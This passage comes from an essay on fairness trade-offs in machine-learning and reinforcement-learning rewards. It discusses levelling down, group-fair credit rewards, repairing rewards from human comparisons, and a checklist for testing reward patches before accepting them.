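Their main example is a system that screens for lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it flags 80 of every 100 white patients who will develop cancer and 60 of every 100 such Black patients. The designer first adjusts it to flag more Black patients with borderline results, which raises the 60 to 70 but causes some false alarms. If going further would cause too many false alarms, the designer can still close the gap by flagging fewer white patients, until their figure also falls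 to 70. The system then misses ten more cancers per 100 among white patients, without catching any it would otherwise have missed.

Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why software tends to take that second step. A rule that two rates must be equal doesn't determine how high they should be, so designers usually pick the most accurate model that satisfies it. Changing a model's decisions reduces accuracy least where its predictions are least certain, and both groups contain such cases. The most accurate way to equalize the rates is therefore to raise one group's rate and lower the other's. The researchers found this pattern when they ran tutorial examples from two widely used fairness toolkits. Because fairness reports usually give only the gap between groups, readers can't tell who lost or whether the loss was necessary.

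They propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates, so that lowering a group's rate never counts as progress. On census data about income, this raised women's rate of favourable predictions to match men's and left men's unchanged, though it reduced overall accuracy more than the usual method did. But favourable predictions weren't scarce. Calls in the call programme are, so a minimum for C would still take calls from A or B.

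The same problem arises in reinforcement learning. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, study a lender whose decisions change applicants' later credit scores. A default hurts the applicant and the lender by different amounts, so they measure a group's outcome by its credit scores and not by the lender's profit. They show that a policy can satisfy a rule requiring equal scores by lowering one group's score without raising the other's. To prevent this, they use a reward with three terms:

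λ_D × (lender's return) + λ_Q × (sum of the groups' scores) + λ_F × (progress towards equality).

The middle term penalises levelling down. Ignoring the lender's return and any discount on later rewards, taking one point from the group that is ahead subtracts λ_Q from the reward and adds λ_F, so levelling down increases the reward whenever λ_F is larger than λ_Q. Blandin and Kash report that suitable weights guarantee that neither group is worse off than under the policy that is best for the lender.

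Some philosophers reply that equality matters in itself, so a more equal outcome is better in one respect even if nobody gains. As Mittelstadt and colleagues point out, few people think only equality matters, and most egalitarians weigh it against people's welfare. Someone who weighs both can still accept a dominated policy if the gain in equality seems large enough.

Levelling down can also have indirect benefits. When a lawsuit challenged marriage licences for same-sex couples in Benton County, Oregon, the county stopped issuing licences to anyone until the validity of the state's marriage law was settled. Supporters of same-sex marriage thought this helped their cause. Jackson, Mississippi, by contrast, closed its public swimming pools when a court ordered it to desegregate them. Both places treated everyone alike by withdrawing something from everyone, but Jackson's closure kept Black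 residents from sharing in a public service.

These replies can justify a loss that helps no other group directly, but only to people who know they are accepting that kind of loss. A hospital that misses ten more cancers for the sake of equality should have to defend that choice without claiming that the loss was needed to help other patients.

### Patching a loss that no reward can remove

The opposite mistake is to believe that some reward would give every group in the call programme all the calls it wants. Staff who believe this will patch the reward after each complaint, and as before, each patch will leave another group without calls until that group complains.

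Suppose group A complains successfully after 2 weeks without calls, B after 4 weeks and C after 14. In every 20-week cycle, A then goes 2 weeks without a call, B goes 4 and C goes 14. On average, A gets 48 calls a week, B gets 27 and C gets 15. Nobody chose that division; it depends on how quickly each group can get the programme's attention, which may have little to do with need.

The reward also becomes harder to defend. After several rounds it contains terms and weights that staff added for separate incidents, and it fits the most recent complaint better than it fits the programme's purpose. Members who lose their calls hear that engineers are correcting an error, when the programme is deciding who should go without. While people wait for a better formula, they don't ask what 30 more calls a week would cost.

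### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

Mapping the front, training oracles and enlarging the model each help to identify a cause, and each cause calls for a different response.

| Diagnosis | Typical evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dominated policy | Another policy helps one group and harms none | Correct the reward or the training |
| Wrong point on the front | No better policy for everyone, but the division isn't what the people responsible would choose | Choose the weights openly |
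| Fixed budget | Everything is in use, and each gain takes resources from another group | Add resources, or decide who waits |
| Model too small | A larger shared model helps the group at no cost to others | Enlarge the model, or split it by group |
| Hidden group membership | Size doesn't help, but telling the model who belongs to which group does | Change the inputs, where the law allows |
| Noise or missing data | Even the group's own oracle does badly | Collect more records or new measurements |

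When several rows apply at once, the order of repairs matters. It makes sense to remove waste before asking people to divide what is left. Open discussion is a poor remedy for a dominated policy, because the groups bargain over a loss that neither needs to bear. If the staff of the two-group programme had called a meeting to choose weights while 20 calls went unmade, A's representatives might reluctantly have given up 5 units to help C, although most of C's gain was possible without any loss to A.

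If the budget is the cause, correcting the reward can't create resources. It changes who goes without, and the designer may mistake the target group's gain for a repair. If the reward is the cause, adding money doesn't fix the problem. Under the original reward, the first 30 extra calls would all go to B, where each call adds more than it would in C, so the programme would pay for a third more calls and C would still get none.

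Enlarging the model can increase the harm from a wrong reward, and it does little to help a group with too few examples. The image classifiers could already fit their training data almost perfectly, so they did not obviously need more capacity. Splitting the model can make a shortage of examples worse.

Information about group membership helps only if the reward encourages the system to use it well. If calls are scarce and the reward is the total benefit, identifying members of C mainly makes it easier to leave them out. But withholding the information from a model that needs it can also do harm. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that when a model can't reliably infer who belongs to which group, enforcing equality may lower every group's results, with no assurance that even the disadvantaged group gains.

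Collecting data is probably the safest remedy if the diagnosis is wrong, but it can take years and doesn't correct a wrong target. Better records of spending would have helped the hospital's risk score predict spending, but the sickest patients could still have missed out. If the limit really is noise, though, giving the group more weight will harm others and barely help the group.

### Repairing a reward from comparisons

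When the diagnosis is a faulty reward, the designer still has to find the fault. Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested on traffic, pandemic, insulin and gardening simulations, keeps the human-written reward and learns a correction to it. For a step in which the system takes action a and moves from state s to state s′, the repaired reward is

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_written(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′),

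where a neural network learns the correction g. In each round, judges compare runs of the current policy with runs of a reference policy, and the network adjusts g so that the preferred run tends to score higher.

If the written reward ranks a worse run above a better one, the correction could raise the better run's score or lower the worse run's score. The method favours lowering, because its designers assume that most harmful errors come from scoring some steps too highly. To see the advantage, suppose a system has three options, X, Y and Z.

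| Option | Written reward | True worth |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 |
| Y | 8 | 9 |
| Z | 3 | 5 |

The system chooses X, the reference policy chooses Z, and the judges prefer Z. If the correction lowers X below 3, the system switches to Y, which is the best option. If the correction instead raises Z above 10, the system copies the reference policy and never tries Y.

The method can also stop too soon. Suppose there were a fourth option with a written reward of 2 and a true worth of 12. Once the system chose Y, the judges would prefer Y to Z, the written reward would also rank Y above Z, and nothing would prompt a further correction. The system would outperform the reference policy without finding the best option.

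In every simulation except traffic, the method outperformed each alternative by a statistically significant margin after at least one round. After the first round, no alternative outperformed it in any of the four simulations. It worked about as well when the reference policy was an untrained network, so the reference doesn't have to be good. The written reward must contain some useful information, because starting from a random reward in the gardening task did not lead to a nearly optimal policy. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

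The number of comparisons is a practical obstacle. Each round used between 361 and 6,241, depending on the task, which would take 6 to 104 hours at one minute per comparison. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used simulated judges because collecting so many judgements from experts would have cost too much. The simulated judges made some mistakes, and doubling the noise in their answers harmed performance in the gardening task. With the noise doubled, a pair they had judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time.

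All the simulated judges also shared one true reward. Real judges may belong to groups that want different things, and the consequences have to be worked out from the method's formulas. Suppose one run is worth 2 units more than another to members of group A, and 2 units less to members of group B. In the model of preferences that the method uses, a judge picks the first run with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

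where d is how much more the first run is worth to that judge. Judges from A therefore pick it 88% of the time and judges from B 12% of the time. If 70% of the judges come from A, the first run wins 65% of the comparisons, and the best-fitting reward scores it 0.63 units higher. If only 30% come from A, it scores 0.63 units lower. The runs and their effects are the same in both cases, so the choice of judges has settled the trade-off.

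The penalties could weaken a minority's influence further. If most judges agree with the written reward about a pair of runs, the method penalizes any correction to those runs' scores, including one that would fit the minority's answers.

Reward repair is therefore better suited to removing waste than to dividing a budget between groups. If one run is better for every group, most judges in each group will prefer it, and a correction learned from all of them together will change the reward in the right direction. To handle disputes between groups, a designer could record each judge's group and learn a separate correction for each group. Where the corrections conflict, the groups may face a trade-off. Learning separate corrections would require enough comparisons from every group, and somebody would still have to decide how to weigh the results.

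### Objections to testing before patching

Measured group outcomes, such as kept appointments or credit scores, are themselves only proxies for health or a good life, and the choice of measure can change a diagnosis. In the face classifier case, generated images improved accuracy for both groups but did not improve the detection rate for both. A designer can reduce the risk of a wrong diagnosis by using at least two measures, keeping them out of the reward, and asking members of each group whether the figures match their experience. If a policy is dominated on one measure but not on another, people have to decide which measure matters more before they can settle the diagnosis.

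Some of the tests are expensive or slow, and a small programme can't train hundreds of policies after every complaint. But reporting each group's outcome separately needs no new training, and it would have exposed the losses in the image classifiers that a single measure of inequality hid. Patching also requires another training run for each new reward, which may harm people before anyone notices. A sensible rule is to begin with the available records and spend more on testing when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse. In an emergency, the designer can apply a patch with an end date and run the tests while it is in force.

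The third objection, a more political one, is that an organisation may stop trying to relax a limit once it has called it genuine. Mittelstadt and colleagues see a version of this problem in fairness research. Because methods have to find a solution in the data at hand, researchers rarely consider measures outside the model, such as paying for more cancer screening. Calling a trade-off "genuine" encourages the same complacency unless the limits are always stated with it. If the organisation says "C can't gain without a loss to A or B while we make 90 calls a week", members can see which decision to challenge. The organisation should publish who sets each limit, what it would cost to relax, and when it will next be reviewed.

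### Checks before accepting a patch

A designer with little time could reasonably adopt the following minimum.

1. Write down which group the patch should help, and by how much, before training on it.
2. Measure every group's outcome before and after the patch, on people kept out of training. Include groups that did not complain and the largest overlaps between groups, and give a margin of error for each figure.
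3. Reject the patch if the target group doesn't clearly gain.
4. If another group loses, search for a version that helps the target group and keeps every other group at its present level. Try different forms of reward as well as different weights.
5. If that search fails, name the limit that seems to force the loss, the evidence for it and the cost of relaxing it. Describe the trade-off as unproven if the evidence is only a failed search.
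6. Have a person with the authority to divide the benefits approve the remaining loss, and tell the groups concerned.
7. Keep the earlier version so that the programme can restore it, as monotone updates do automatically for prediction models, and measure every group again after a fixed period.

In the call programme, doubling C's weight would pass the third check, but the second check would already have shown the losses to A and B. The search in the fourth check would find no way to spare both A and B with 90 calls, but it would find the equal division, under which only A loses. The programme's managers would then have to either decide whether C's gain of 9 units justifies A's loss of 15 or fund 30 more calls reserved for C.
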